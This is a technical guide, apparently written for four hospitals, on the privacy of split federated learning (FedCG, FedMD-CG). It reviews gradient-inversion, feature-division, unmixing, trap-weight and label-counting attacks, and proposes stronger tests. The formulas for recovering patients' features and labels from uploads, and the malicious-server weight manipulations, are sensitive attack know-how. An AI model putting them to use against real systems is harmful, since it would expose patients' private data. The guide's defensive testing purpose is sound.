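FedCG, FedMD-CG and FedFG were all tested on the same small network, LeNet-5, with the same cut after the two convolutional layers. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, the standard LeNet-5 has 62,006 weights. The possible cuts divide them as follows, counting convolutional features after pooling (the step that shrinks each feature map):

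| Cut after | Weights kept on the device | Features per image | Weights in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 456 (0.7%) | 1,176 | 61,550 |
| Second convolutional layer (the published cut) | 2,872 (4.6%) | 400 | 59,134 |
| First fully connected layer | 50,992 (82.2%) | 120 | 11,014 |
| Second fully connected layer | 61,156 (98.6%) | 84 | 850 |

The published cut keeps about 5 percent of the weights private, and its features are still close to the input. They form 16 maps of 5 by 5 numbers. Each number depends on a patch of at most 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps preserve the rough layout of the image. An attacker building a substitute extractor has to imitate only two layers.

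This cut doesn't save bandwidth either. FedMD-CG's generator ends in a fully connected layer with 400 outputs. Even with seven inputs, that layer would have 3,200 parameters, more than the whole extractor, so a client uploads more than it would under FedAvg.

A deeper cut should make inputs harder to recover. After a fully connected layer, every feature depends on the whole image and no longer has a fixed position in it. There are fewer features, and the attacker has to imitate many more weights. The head's gradient also shrinks, from 59,134 numbers to as few as 850. The generator is probably easier to train too, since it must produce only 84 or 120 numbers instead of a stack of maps. A deeper cut protects labels and membership much less, because clients still upload the last layer, which leaked the most in the membership tests by Mazzone and colleagues.

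The drawback of a deeper cut is that each client trains more of the network alone. In several of the FedCG tests, a client had 2,000 training images. With the deepest cut, it would train 61,156 weights on only those images and share the training of just 850 weights with the other clients.

Liang and colleagues analysed this trade-off for a simple linear model. Each client has N examples with d inputs each, σ² is the noise in the labels, and ρ² measures how much the clients' true tasks differ. The prediction is a mixture, with weight α on a model trained locally and 1 − α on one trained by everyone. The error is lowest at

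α* = ρ² / (ρ² + (d/N) · σ²)

If the two terms in the denominator are equal, α* is one half. With four times as much data per client, it rises to 0.8. Clients should therefore rely more on local training when they have plenty of data or differ a lot from one another, and share more when data are scarce or noisy.

The formula mixes the predictions of two complete models, so it doesn't determine which layer to cut at. Liang and colleagues treat α as a proxy for the share of layers kept local. In one test, networks with some layers local and the rest shared predicted mood from what people typed on their phones better than fully local or fully shared networks did, but the data were only 572 samples from 14 people.

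Nobody has yet shown how well the generator schemes work on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues left that to future work, and FedFG still used LeNet-5 in 2026. The problem of training alone gets much worse in deeper networks. A ResNet-18 with ten classes has about 11 million weights, with only 5,130 in the last layer.

Recent schemes get around this by starting from a public pretrained extractor. In *HE-OFT* (2026), all clients use the same frozen public network, and each trains a head and a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter never leaves the device. Each client encrypts the change in its head and uploads it once, and the server combines these changes without decrypting them.

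*The Gaussian-Head OFL Family* (2026) describes a scheme in which clients send summary statistics instead of training heads. Each client runs its data through a frozen public extractor, then sends statistics such as the number of examples in each class and the sum of their features. The server calculates a head from the totals across clients, and if the scheme uses secure aggregation, the server receives only those totals. Without secure aggregation, a client with only one example of a class sends that example's exact features to a server that also has the extractor that produced them.

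A public extractor makes a deep cut practical, but then at most its adapter is secret. Both schemes therefore rely on encryption or secure aggregation to protect what clients upload.

The four hospitals have to settle this by experiment. They could start with the deepest cut, sharing only the head, and move the cut towards the input until the accuracy is good enough. Then they could add a generator at that cut and keep it only if the gain in accuracy justifies the extra upload. If they start from a public network, they should test the scheme against an attacker who has the same network.

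## Test whether inputs can be reconstructed from the uploads

The papers on FedCG and FedMD-CG both include a reconstruction test. In each test, the server attacks one client with the gradient-matching search from 2019, and the score is the PSNR between the client's image and the attacker's reconstruction. Wu and colleagues report the same average scores in their preprint and their 2022 conference paper. In the conference version, they add the spread across runs and describe the server as semi-honest (honest-but-curious) instead of malicious.

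### The published scores

What the attacker matches depends on the scheme. Against FedAvg, the server has the whole network and matches the whole gradient. Against FedSplit, which shares only the head, it matches the head's gradient. Against FedCG it also has the client's generator, so it searches for the dummy image x′ that minimises

‖g − g′‖² + α · Σ_c [ (mean_c − μ_c)² + (var_c − v_c)² ]

g is the head's gradient for the client's image, and g′ is its gradient for the dummy image. The sum runs over the feature maps. For each map c, mean_c and var_c are the average and variance of the dummy image's features, and μ_c and v_c are those of the generator's output. The attacker computes the dummy image's features using an extractor with random weights.

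Wu and colleagues tested three collections: CIFAR-10, digits from several sources (Digit5) and photographs of office objects (Office-Caltech10). All scores are in decibels.

| Scheme | CIFAR-10 | Digit5 | Office-Caltech10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 24.14 | 26.82 | 23.14 |
| FedAvg with noise of variance 0.001 | 20.30 | 20.20 | 18.78 |
| FedAvg with noise of variance 0.1 | 6.81 | 6.32 | 6.38 |
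| FedSplit (head only) | 6.23 | 5.47 | 5.61 |
| FedCG | 8.99 | 7.85 | 7.57 |

The heavier noise stopped the attack about as well as FedCG, which keeps the extractor on the device, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 47.2 to 35.4 percent. FedCG reached 47.5 percent.

Luo and colleagues ran the same kind of test on handwritten characters (EMNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They included FedPer, a method by Arivazhagan and colleagues that reverses the split by sharing the feature extractor and keeping the classifier on the device.

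| Scheme | EMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 24.54 | 22.63 | 29.22 |
| FedPer (extractor only) | 23.55 | 19.66 | 14.84 |
| LG-FedAvg (head only) | 6.78 | 6.33 | 8.75 |
| FedCG | 7.05 | 6.98 | 9.87 |
| FedMD-CG | 6.95 | 7.02 | 9.69 |

FedPer's row is the most useful for a designer. On handwritten characters, uploading only the extractor leaked almost as much as uploading everything. Luo and colleagues conclude that nobody should share extractors this way, and their scores support that.

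### What a score below 11 dB means

An attacker who has learned nothing can also get the scores in the two tables, so they don't show that sharing only the head is slightly more private than adding a generator. Suppose every pixel of an image is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the attacker submits a grey square with every pixel at 0.5, the mean squared error is 1/12 and the PSNR is 10 · log₁₀(12), or about 10.8 dB. Submitting random noise instead doubles the error to 1/6 and lowers the PSNR to 7.8 dB.

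Real photographs are less varied than random pixels, so a grey square scores higher on them. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a square of the average colour scores roughly 12 dB. A grey square scores lower on handwriting. If a fifth of the pixels are white and the rest black, a mid-grey square scores 6.0 dB and an all-black one scores 7.0 dB.

The reconstructions from all the schemes with a hidden extractor therefore score about as well as a blind guess, or worse. The attack failed, and Wu and colleagues saw "no clear patterns" in the reconstructed images. The 2.8 dB gap between FedSplit and FedCG on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the spread between runs, so it isn't chance, but it is about the same size as the gap between guessing noise and guessing grey. A smooth failed reconstruction scores higher than a noisy one even when it contains no more of the client's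 image.

For the same reason, these scores can't show that the generator is safe to share. Luo and colleagues infer from the small differences that a generator adds little risk of leakage. But when an attack recovers nothing from the head alone and nothing from the head and generator together, its scores don't measure how much risk the generator adds.

### What the tests leave out

The attacker in these tests had little chance of succeeding because it used a random feature extractor, whose weights differ from those of the client's extractor. Even if the search found a dummy image whose features under the random extractor exactly matched the client's features, that image would be different from the client's. The low scores therefore mostly reflect the choice of a random extractor.

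The attacker also had no images of its own. With similar public images, it could have trained a substitute extractor, or at least steered the search towards plausible images. It made little use of the generator as well. A generator can produce any number of artificial feature vectors for any class, but with 16 feature maps, the extra term in the search uses only 32 numbers.

The attacker has the extractor's weights and gradient in the FedAvg row but lacks both in the FedSplit row. Neither paper reports a control attack with the true extractor weights but only the head's gradient, which would show how much of the protection depends on keeping the weights secret.

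In one respect, though, the tests made the attack easier, because the attacker had a clean gradient computed at known head weights. In FedCG's training, each client has 2,000 images in four of the six settings and makes 20 passes through them in batches of 16, which comes to 125 steps per pass and 2,500 steps before each upload. The optimiser, Adam, also rescales each weight's step separately, so the change in the head isn't proportional to a sum of gradients. The extractor changes throughout, and the server doesn't see those changes.

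FedMD-CG's uploads are closer to the test conditions. A client takes 20 steps of plain gradient descent in batches of 64, so an upload combines 20 gradients instead of 2,500. But the head also trains on generated features, and the server doesn't know the noise used to generate them.

These two faults probably both exaggerate the difference between 24 dB and 6 dB. The clean gradient probably makes FedAvg look more dangerous than it is in real training, and the weak attacker probably makes the split look safer than it is.

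### Defences that failed against a better attack

Soteria, a defence published in 2021, shows why a failed attack doesn't prove that a defence works. It alters the gradient of one fully connected layer so that the layer no longer reveals the features of the client's images. Existing attacks then produced unrecognisable pictures. In 2022, Balunović and colleagues recovered images anyway in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, by ignoring the altered layer and matching the gradients of the others. Their method doesn't apply to the local-extractor split, where the client withholds the extractor's gradient altogether, but a test of the split could still mislead if it uses only attacks that nobody has adapted to it.

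Attacks have also improved a great deal on the same data. On CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, *Generative Gradient Inversion via Over-Parameterized Networks in Federated Learning* (Zhang, 2023) reports an average of 31.40 dB for a new attack and 11.05 dB for its closest competitor. Someone testing with only the older attack would have seen a score no better than that of a grey square and might have concluded that batches of 128 were safe.

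Li et al. (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, built an attack to audit defences. It searches only among images that a generative network trained on public pictures can produce, which makes up for some of the information that a defence removes from the gradient. Fang (2023), in *GIFD*, also searches with a generative network and reports that the attack still works under different defences and batch sizes. Li et al. use search methods that don't need derivatives, but the attacker still needs an extractor to compute the gradient that each candidate image would produce. These attacks become a serious test of the split once the attacker has a substitute extractor.

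### How much risk there was to remove

The split can only remove risk that exists without it, and in realistic training that risk is often much smaller than one would expect from the 24 dB figure. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, tested nine attacks in ordinary federated training with no defence. Many of them worked on a single gradient, but none was effective once clients trained on several batches before uploading. The best was Robbing the Fed, which requires the server to insert two extra fully connected layers in front of the network, and these made the network train much worse. Under the local-extractor split, those layers and their gradients would stay on the device.

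Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, studied a case close to the four hospitals. Eight simulated clients each held between 8 and 512 chest X-rays and made one pass through them per round, in batches of 4 or 8. A ninth client trained on a single image. The attacker began each search from an average of public chest X-rays. The reconstruction was closer to the original than that average only for the ninth client. Late in training, reconstructions from the other clients began to look like real X-rays, but none matched an image in the training set.

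They also found that the attack failed when the attacker lacked the shared network's current weights. In their experience, hiding only the most important layers could be enough to prevent it. They were considering encryption, but the observation also supports keeping layers on the device, at least against an attacker who has no substitute for those layers.

Valadi and colleagues studied which conditions still allow gradient matching to work when the server has the whole network, and found that small design choices made a large difference. A ResNet-18 that normalises its features before each convolution leaked recognisable images, while one that normalises them afterwards didn't. The second kind also leaked when clients trained with fixed normalisation averages instead of computing them from each batch. Of the modern classifiers trained on full-size photographs, only Swin-T leaked partly recognisable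 images, and only when the batch held a single image. With two, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise.

They also found a way to get more out of batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its features by the batch's own average and variance. Clients often upload a running average for each such layer, and with the usual settings the new value is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's average. The server sent out the old value, so after a single local step it can solve for the batch's average exactly:

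batch average = 10 · (new value) − 9 · (old value)

When the feature extractor stays on the device, any normalisation layer in the head can still leak information about the inputs through the running averages that clients upload. Clients can avoid this leak by keeping those averages on the device.

The findings are reassuring for large networks, but the FedCG and FedMD-CG tests used the small LeNet-5. Valadi and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover small convolutional networks at low resolution, which are common in medical imaging and resemble the set-ups they found vulnerable. They tested only one image per setting. They also mention earlier work that recovered data from updates accumulated over several passes, so taking many local steps makes reconstruction harder but doesn't rule it out.

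These results suggest that the split removes the most risk when clients have few images, take few local steps or train a small network. It also blocks the division attack on inputs and attacks that plant special layers in front of the network, however large the network is. For a large pretrained classifier trained on thousands of images per round, gradient matching is unlikely to work even without the split.

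A regulator may still object to a small risk. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) reviewed it and concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information. IMY thought an attack would not be simple but could let someone reconstruct another participant's private data. The providers did not extend the project. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project assesses its own risks.

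Keeping the extractor on the device would not by itself have answered IMY's objection, because a head is also a set of local model weights. The pilot also used tables of patient data, whereas the evidence above comes almost entirely from images. In a network for tabular data, the first layer is usually fully connected, so under full sharing a server could recover a single patient's record by simple division. The split would prevent this, which may make it more valuable for tables than for photographs, but nobody has tested either generator scheme on such data.

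### A stronger test

A better test starts by recording real uploads from early, middle and late rounds. The tester tries to reconstruct inputs from these uploads and, separately, from the clean gradient of a single image. The clean gradient gives the worst case for one step, and comparing it with the real uploads shows how much protection the training schedule adds. Since the server can store every upload, the attacker should also get uploads from several rounds of the same client at once.

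The tester then repeats the attack with better and better extractors:

| Extractor the attacker uses | What it means if the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Random weights, as in the published tests | The head's gradient exposes inputs even to a badly equipped server |
| The starting weights the server sent out | Clients need to draw their own starting weights |
| A public pretrained network | Private fine-tuning changed the extractor too little |
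| A substitute trained on public images | Keeping the weights on the device is not enough |
| An extractor trained by another client | One dishonest client can defeat the split |
| The client's true extractor | The protection depends entirely on keeping the extractor secret |

The last row is also a check on the attack. If the attack fails even with the true extractor, either the features don't retain enough information to reconstruct the image or the attack is weak. To find out which, the tester can run the same attack on the full gradient of the same image. If it fails there too, its failure against the split isn't evidence that the split protects the image.

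The tester should try several kinds of attack on each extractor. These should include at least two versions of gradient matching, one with squared distance, which Wu and colleagues say suits LeNet better, and one with the cosine distance and smoothing from Geiping and colleagues. The tester should also try a search guided by a generative network and a two-step attack that recovers the features from the head's first layer and then inverts them. Wu and colleagues have published their code, including the attack. The code's default settings leave out the term that pulls the extractor towards the generator and use batches of 8, so anyone repeating the published test has to change both.

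Valadi and colleagues offer a first check that takes less computation than an attack and can be run by anyone who has the original image, as a client does. It moves in a straight line from random noise to that image. At each point, it records whether any of ten random steps brings the gradients closer together than a step of the same length towards the image. If this happens along most of the line, matching gradients doesn't guide the search towards the image. The check takes about 4,000 passes through the network, while a single attack takes roughly 10,000 passes that each need more computation. It can rule an attack out more reliably than it can confirm one, because two networks that the check suggested were vulnerable still resisted reconstruction. It also stopped distinguishing between networks at 224 by 224 pixels. A hospital could run it on the head's gradient with each extractor in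 the table.

Scores need a baseline that matches the data. Hatamizadeh and colleagues compare each reconstruction with the picture the attacker started from:

relative leakage = (S(original, reconstruction) − S(original, starting picture)) / S(original, starting picture)

S is the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical images. A value of zero or below means that the attack added nothing to what the attacker already had. This matters a lot for chest X-rays, because an average of public X-rays already looks like a chest and had a similarity of 0.37 to one patient's image. A positive value still has to be checked by looking at the reconstructions, because those with a similarity of about 0.5 could be unrecognisable.

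A matching test measures whether a reconstruction can be linked to its original, which is closer to what a patient would care about. The tester mixes the original with many other images of the same kind, then uses features from a separate pretrained network to find the one closest to the reconstruction. With 1,000 candidates, a useless reconstruction would be matched to its original about once in 1,000 tries. If blurred X-ray reconstructions are matched to the right patients far more often than that, the uploads leak private information even if the PSNR is low.

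An average result over many images can hide the few that leak, so the tester should also report the worst cases. For the four hospitals, these probably include images from the hospital with the fewest X-rays and images with a diagnosis that appears only once. If the attack works on a single-image gradient but not on real uploads, the hospitals are relying on their training schedule for protection. They should then set a minimum number of images and local steps per upload, and repeat the test whenever they change either minimum.

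## Work out what the head's upload reveals about labels and features

An attacker who can't reconstruct an image may still learn its label and features. If the head's gradient comes from a single example, the server can recover both with a few divisions, without the extractor or a search.

### One example

Take a head with a single fully connected layer. It gives each class k a score s_k = w_k·h + b_k, where h is the feature vector. If p is the softmax of these scores, the cross-entropy loss for true class c is

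L = −log p_c = −s_c + log Σ exp(s_j)

Differentiating with respect to s_k gives p_k − y_k, where y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. By the chain rule, the gradients in the upload are

∂L/∂b_k = p_k − y_k

∂L/∂w_k = (p_k − y_k) · h

Suppose the features are (2, 0, 1), the head's probabilities are (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and the true class is 2.

| Class | Bias gradient | Weight gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
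|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | (0.4, 0, 0.2) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | −0.5 | (−1, 0, −0.5) | (2, 0, 1) |
| 3 | 0.3 | (0.6, 0, 0.3) | (2, 0, 1) |

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so only the true class can have a negative bias gradient. In this example, that is class 2. Dividing row 2 of the weight gradient, (−1, 0, −0.5), by the class's bias gradient, −0.5, gives the features exactly. Dividing each of the other two rows by its own bias gradient gives the same result.

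Leaving out the biases doesn't help much. Each row is still a multiple of h, so the server learns the features except for their overall scale. If the extractor ends in a ReLU, the features can't be negative, and the row with negative entries still identifies the label.

In *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025) start with this division and then work back through the convolutional layers to the image. The division needs only the head's gradient, but working back to the image also requires the convolutional layers' weights and gradients, which stay on the device under the local-extractor split.

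### How a batch mixes the features

Now add a second example to the batch, with features (0, 4, 2), probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and true class 1. The client uploads the average of the two gradients:

| Class | Bias gradient | Weight gradient | Result of the division | True features for that class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | (0.2, −0.6, −0.2) | (−4, 12, 4) | (0, 4, 2) |
| 2 | −0.2 | (−0.5, 0.2, −0.15) | (2.5, −1, 0.75) | (2, 0, 1) |
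| 3 | 0.25 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.35) | (1.2, 1.6, 1.4) | No example |

The negative biases still reveal both labels, but every division now returns a mixture of the two examples' features. Row 2 comes fairly close to the first example's features because the model gave class 2 a probability of only 0.1 on the second example. Row 1 is far from the second example's features because the model gave class 1 a probability of 0.2 on the first example, almost as large as its error of 0.3 on the second.

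With many classes, this interference can nearly disappear. An untrained network with 1,000 classes gives each one a probability of about 0.001. In a batch of eight examples with different labels, dividing a class's row then gives about 1.007 times the right features, minus about 0.001 times each of the other seven feature vectors. With ten classes, it gives 4.5 times the right features minus half of each of the others. *Enhancing Privacy against Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Eloul, Silavong and colleagues, 2022) tested this division on handwritten digits (10 classes) and photographs of faces (5,749 classes). The error was very low for faces when no two examples in the batch shared a label. When labels repeated, the error was about as large as the data, because the row for a class blends all its examples.

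As training goes on, the network becomes confident about most examples. If it gives an example's true class a probability of 0.99, the error is only 0.01, and other examples can easily mask it. Zhang, Chen and Li (2022), in *Privacy Leakage of Adversarial Training Models in Federated Learning Systems*, measured this effect on trained ImageNet classifiers, using batches of 256 images with no repeated labels. They recovered nearly perfect features for fewer than 1,000 of 5,000 images on an ordinary ResNet-18, but for about 3,500 on a ResNet-18 trained with adversarial examples, which are images altered to make the network fail. The alterations keep the probability of the true class low, so each image contributes strongly to its own row. These figures use the best of five random batches for each image, which is appropriate for a worst-case test but overstates average recovery.

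For a hospital, this suggests that the records most at risk are the ones the network gets wrong, especially if no other record in the batch has the same diagnosis. Records of rare diseases are likely to meet both conditions.

### Separating the mixtures

The cocktail party problem is to pick out individual voices from several recordings of a room in which everyone talks at once. Kariyappa, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Cocktail Party Attack*, noticed that the gradient of a fully connected layer poses the same problem. Each neuron's weight gradient is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs across the batch, so it acts like one microphone. In matrix form,

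G = A·X

The rows of G are the neurons' gradients, the rows of X are the examples' inputs to the layer, and A contains the mixing weights. The server has only G, so it searches for an unmixing matrix U such that U·G recovers the rows of X.

The attack uses independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals. It starts with a random U and adjusts it until the recovered rows have the properties expected of real inputs. The values in a mixture of independent signals tend to be closer to a bell curve than the values in the signals themselves, so the search favours rows whose values are far from a bell curve. It also penalises rows of U that point in similar directions, to avoid finding the same example several times. When the layer's inputs are features from a ReLU, the search favours rows with many zeros whose other values all have the same sign.

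None of these steps uses the extractor, and the server doesn't need similar data, though Kariyappa and colleagues tuned the attack's settings on one separate batch. The search is also fairly small, with n × n unknowns for n examples, however long each input is. For 64 images of 12,288 values each, it has 4,096 unknowns, compared with 786,432 for gradient matching.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested the attack on VGG-16, an image classifier whose last three layers are fully connected, with batches of 32 to 1,024 ImageNet photographs. Most of the recovered feature vectors pointed in almost the same direction as the true ones, though results were slightly worse for the largest batches. The server was honest-but-curious and did not alter any weights. However, the client computed a single gradient on a fixed, pretrained network, which is easier to attack than an upload after local training.

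The attack works only if the layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples in the batch. This limit applies to the total number of examples, so adding several clients' gradients together protects their features only if their batches together contain more examples than the layer has neurons.

### One layer or three

Because of the limit on neurons, the choice of cut matters for features as well as inputs. With LeNet-5, the device uploads three fully connected layers at the published cut and only the last one at the deepest cut.

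| | One-layer head | Three-layer head |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the layers | 84 inputs, 10 scores | 400 inputs, then 120, 84 and 10 outputs |
| Where the extractor's features leak | The last layer's gradient | The first layer's gradient |
| Features at risk per image | 84 | 400 |
| Most examples that unmixing can separate | 9 | 120 |
| Can one example have a neuron to itself? | No, every example affects every score | Yes, if it alone activates that neuron |
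| Where labels leak | The last layer's gradient | The last layer's gradient |

The one-layer head has a limit of nine instead of ten because the values p_k − y_k add up to zero. The tenth row of the gradient is the negative of the sum of the other nine, so it adds no information. A one-layer head for 1,000 classes would raise the limit to 999 examples, so this protection depends on having few classes.

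FedCG's batches of 16 are too large to unmix with the one-layer head but well within the limit for the three-layer head. The three-layer head also leaks features in a simpler way. If only one example in the batch activates a neuron, the division still recovers that example's features exactly.

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021), in *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, counted how often this happens by chance. With 1,000 neurons, random weights and batches of 100, they recovered about 6 percent of handwritten digits, 26 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 22 percent of ImageNet photographs with no error. They also recovered 25 percent of the texts in a set of film reviews, where the layer's inputs were word embeddings. Over 30 passes of training on the digits, the share the network leaked rose from 5 to 17 percent. Most of these tests recovered the network's inputs. The arithmetic is the same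 when the layer's inputs are features, but the rates could differ, and a head with 120 neurons gives fewer chances than one with 1,000.

### When the server alters the head

A malicious server can make such isolation much more common. Boenisch and colleagues make a random half of each neuron's weights negative and the other half positive but slightly smaller in size. If the inputs are never negative, as with pixels or ReLU features, most examples then give the neuron a total below zero and don't activate it. An example that does activate the neuron is often the only one that does.

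With these "trap weights", the server recovered 45.7 percent of ImageNet photographs in batches of 100, compared with 21.8 percent with random weights. For the film reviews, the share rose from 25.4 to 65.4 percent. With a smaller layer of 200 neurons and batches of 20, a setup closer to FedCG's head, the server still recovered 36 to 72 percent of images, depending on the collection.

Under the local-extractor split, the same attack on the head's first layer would let the server recover features. It can't recover images this way, because in convolutional networks the attack also rewrites the convolutional layers to pass the image through unchanged, and here the client controls those layers. The server must also choose how much smaller to make the positive weights, which depends on the data. A shared generator would probably help, because the server could tune the weights on artificial features.

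Trap weights need a ReLU after the altered layer, so they don't work on a one-layer head, but the formula for the head's gradient points to a simpler attack. If the server gives class 2 a very low bias, every example's probability for that class is close to zero. Then p_2 − y_2 is about −1 for examples of class 2 and about 0 for all others. Row 2 of the weight gradient therefore contains essentially only the features of class 2 examples, and dividing it by the bias gradient for class 2 gives their average. If the batch has only one such example, the server recovers its features almost exactly. In the batch of two above, the division would return approximately (2, 0, 1) instead of (2.5, −1, 0.75).

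Clients could notice this change because their loss on class 2 would be very large. Boenisch and colleagues similarly consider an attack by Wen and colleagues easy to detect. That attack isolates one example by setting many of the last layer's weights to zero, and it needs many updates from the same client. Trap weights are harder to spot, since on ImageNet their distribution was almost the same as that of ordinary random weights.

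### Features after many local steps

In real training, an upload usually combines many gradients, which protects features in three ways.

The number of examples in an upload can grow to 2,000 images in FedCG and 1,280 in FedMD-CG, far above the 120 that unmixing could separate in their heads. Isolating examples by chance or with trap weights also becomes harder. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients of 20 batches of 100 digits, the share they could recover fell from 54 to 2 percent.

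An image's features also change between steps because the client trains its extractor, so each gradient from that image contains a different version of them. Boenisch and colleagues attacked a fully connected network, where the first layer receives the same pixels every time, and recovered 58 percent of a client's CIFAR-10 images after one pass through the data and 62 percent after five. In a convolutional network, training altered the layers in front of the attacked one, and the distance between the original and recovered ImageNet photographs rose from 0.001 after one pass to 139 after two. Training the extractor on the device should make recovery less accurate in the same way.

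The optimiser can also distort the ratio that the division relies on. The first step of Adam, which FedCG's clients use, moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount, up or down according to the gradient's sign. In the single-example case, row 2 and its bias would then give (1, 0, 1) instead of (2, 0, 1). This would reveal which features are zero but not the size of the others.

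A client with very few images gets much less of this protection. If a hospital contributes 30 X-rays and takes one step of plain gradient descent, the conditions are close to those in which unmixing works.

### Recovering the labels

Labels are harder to hide than features, because the server doesn't have to separate the examples to count them. Averaging the bias gradients over a batch of B examples and rearranging gives

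number of examples of class k = B · (average p_k − bias gradient for class k)

In the batch of two, the average probabilities are (0.45, 0.3, 0.25) and the bias gradients are (−0.05, −0.2, 0.25). The formula gives (1, 1, 0), which is correct. The only unknown is the average probability, and attacks differ mainly in how they deal with it.

Zhao and colleagues' iDLG avoids the problem by using only the gradient's signs, which always works for one example. GradInversion, a 2021 attack by Yin and colleagues, extends this to batches. It picks the classes with the lowest values in the last layer's gradient, assuming that no label repeats. Eloul and colleagues point out that signs become unreliable when the batch isn't much smaller than the number of classes. For example, in a batch of 64 with ten equally likely classes, a class needs at least seven examples before its bias gradient turns negative.

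In *Towards General Deep Leakage in Federated Learning*, Geng, Mou and colleagues (2021) estimate the missing probabilities and the typical size of the features by running dummy images through the network. Their method counts repeated labels. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it recovered 94 to 100 percent of labels in batches of 4 to 256, with each label appearing two or four times. GradInversion recovered only about half the labels in batches of 16 where one label appeared nine times.

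Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AFGI*, compared three methods on a trained ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs:

| Batch size | iDLG | GradInversion | AFGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 78.5% | 87.2% | 98.9% |
| 8 | 58.1% | 75.3% | 87.0% |
| 64 | 46.1% | 66.5% | 79.2% |

Geng and colleagues used the much smaller LeNet, so their higher scores don't show that their method is better than AFGI.

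The sign rules need only the upload, but some of the other methods also need the extractor. AFGI finds repeated labels by passing the gradient through the network's last convolutional block, which a client keeps private under the local-extractor split. Geng and colleagues' dummy images must also pass through the extractor. A FedCG server could instead run artificial features through the head to estimate the average probabilities. Nobody has tested this, but it is simple and uses only what the server already has.

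Many local steps don't hide labels as well as they hide features. With plain gradient descent, the total change in a class's bias depends on how many examples of that class the client used, summed over all the steps. Geng and colleagues divide the change in weights by the number of steps and the step size, then treat the result as one gradient. If the client has gone through its whole dataset, the counts describe that dataset instead of one batch. The estimate gets rougher as the model's predicted probabilities change during training, and Adam distorts it further. But a server only needs a rough estimate to learn that most of a clinic's patients have a particular disease.

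### Hiding the last layer does not hide the labels

Labels leak from the last layer's gradient. Some schemes therefore encrypt only that layer, and the reverse split withholds its gradient by keeping the whole head on the device. *GDBR* (Zhang and Chow, 2024) showed that an attacker can still recover the labels from the gradient of an earlier layer, by working forwards from that layer to the class scores.

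It starts with a neuron in the last layer whose gradient the server can see. Multiplying each of its weights by that weight's gradient and adding up the results gives the neuron's output times the slope of the loss with respect to that output. The server estimates the typical output from public images, or from random noise, and divides by it to get the slope. It then uses the head's weights W to carry the slopes forward. For a fully connected layer, the slopes at its inputs equal Wᵀ times the slopes at its outputs, so the server can solve for the outputs:

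slopes at outputs = (W·Wᵀ)⁻¹ · W · (slopes at inputs)

Repeating this layer by layer gives an estimate of the average p − y, and the counting formula does the rest.

Zhang and Chow tested label recovery on batches of 64 with random labels. When the server had similar images, their attack scored 81 percent for LeNet on digits, 84 percent for a VGG network on CIFAR-10 and 95 percent for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The score is the number of correctly recovered labels divided by the combined size of the true and recovered sets, counting shared labels once, so a score of 80 percent means that about 89 percent of the labels were right. When the server used random noise instead, the scores were 83, 85 and 92 percent. A vision transformer was harder to attack, with scores of about 54 to 70 percent when the server had similar images.

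They also tested clients that take up to four local steps with batches of 32. For LeNet on digits, the score fell from about 82 percent after one step to between 62 and 66 percent after four. For AlexNet on house numbers, it fell from about 71 percent to between 10 and 26 percent. Identifying which classes were present was easier, with scores of 97 percent or more for LeNet and 65 to 85 percent for AlexNet after four steps.

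The reverse split therefore can't be relied on to hide labels, but the attack works only if the server knows the head's weights. In Zhang and Chow's setting, it knows them mainly in the first round, because it sends every client a complete starting model. After that, a private head changes on the device. In their tests, the server also gave the head positive starting weights and replaced the final pooling layer in ResNets, though the positive weights made only a small difference in the network where they checked. Clients using the reverse split could draw their own starting weights for the head, which would remove the information the attack needs, but no one has reported how well that works.

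The result also matters for the local-extractor split, because encrypting only the last layer of a three-layer head would leave the other two layers unencrypted in the upload. The server would know their weights, and the last layer's weights from at least the first round, so it could attempt the same attack.

### Class counts that clients send openly

FedMD-CG's clients send the server their exact class counts, which it uses as weights. The server in Wu and colleagues' FedCG gets only dataset sizes, so it would have to infer the class proportions from the head, with some error. Luo and colleagues write that FedMD-CG has the same level of privacy protection as FedCG, which may be true for images but isn't true for labels.

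Exact class counts can also help a server recover features from the generator. When a FedMD-CG client has only one example of a class, the generator's loss trains it to imitate that example's features. A curious server could look for counts of one, feed that class label into the client's generator and average the outputs. The other terms in the loss would blur the result, and nobody has measured how close it comes to the patient's real features. But the server wouldn't need a gradient, and the many local steps that protect features in the head's upload would give the generator more training on them.

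The four hospitals agreed that the server may learn features and the mix of diagnoses, provided that neither can be traced to a patient. A diagnosis with only one case might be traceable, whether the server gets the count from the hospital or estimates it from the head. Before training, each hospital should check how many X-rays it has for each diagnosis and merge or leave out any class with only a few. Because it has the true features, it can then run the division and the unmixing attack on its own uploads, including some from its smallest batches, and record how closely each recovered vector matches a real one. If the match is close for even one patient, the hospitals would have to find out what an attacker could do with that vector.

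## Check whether recovered features lead back to inputs

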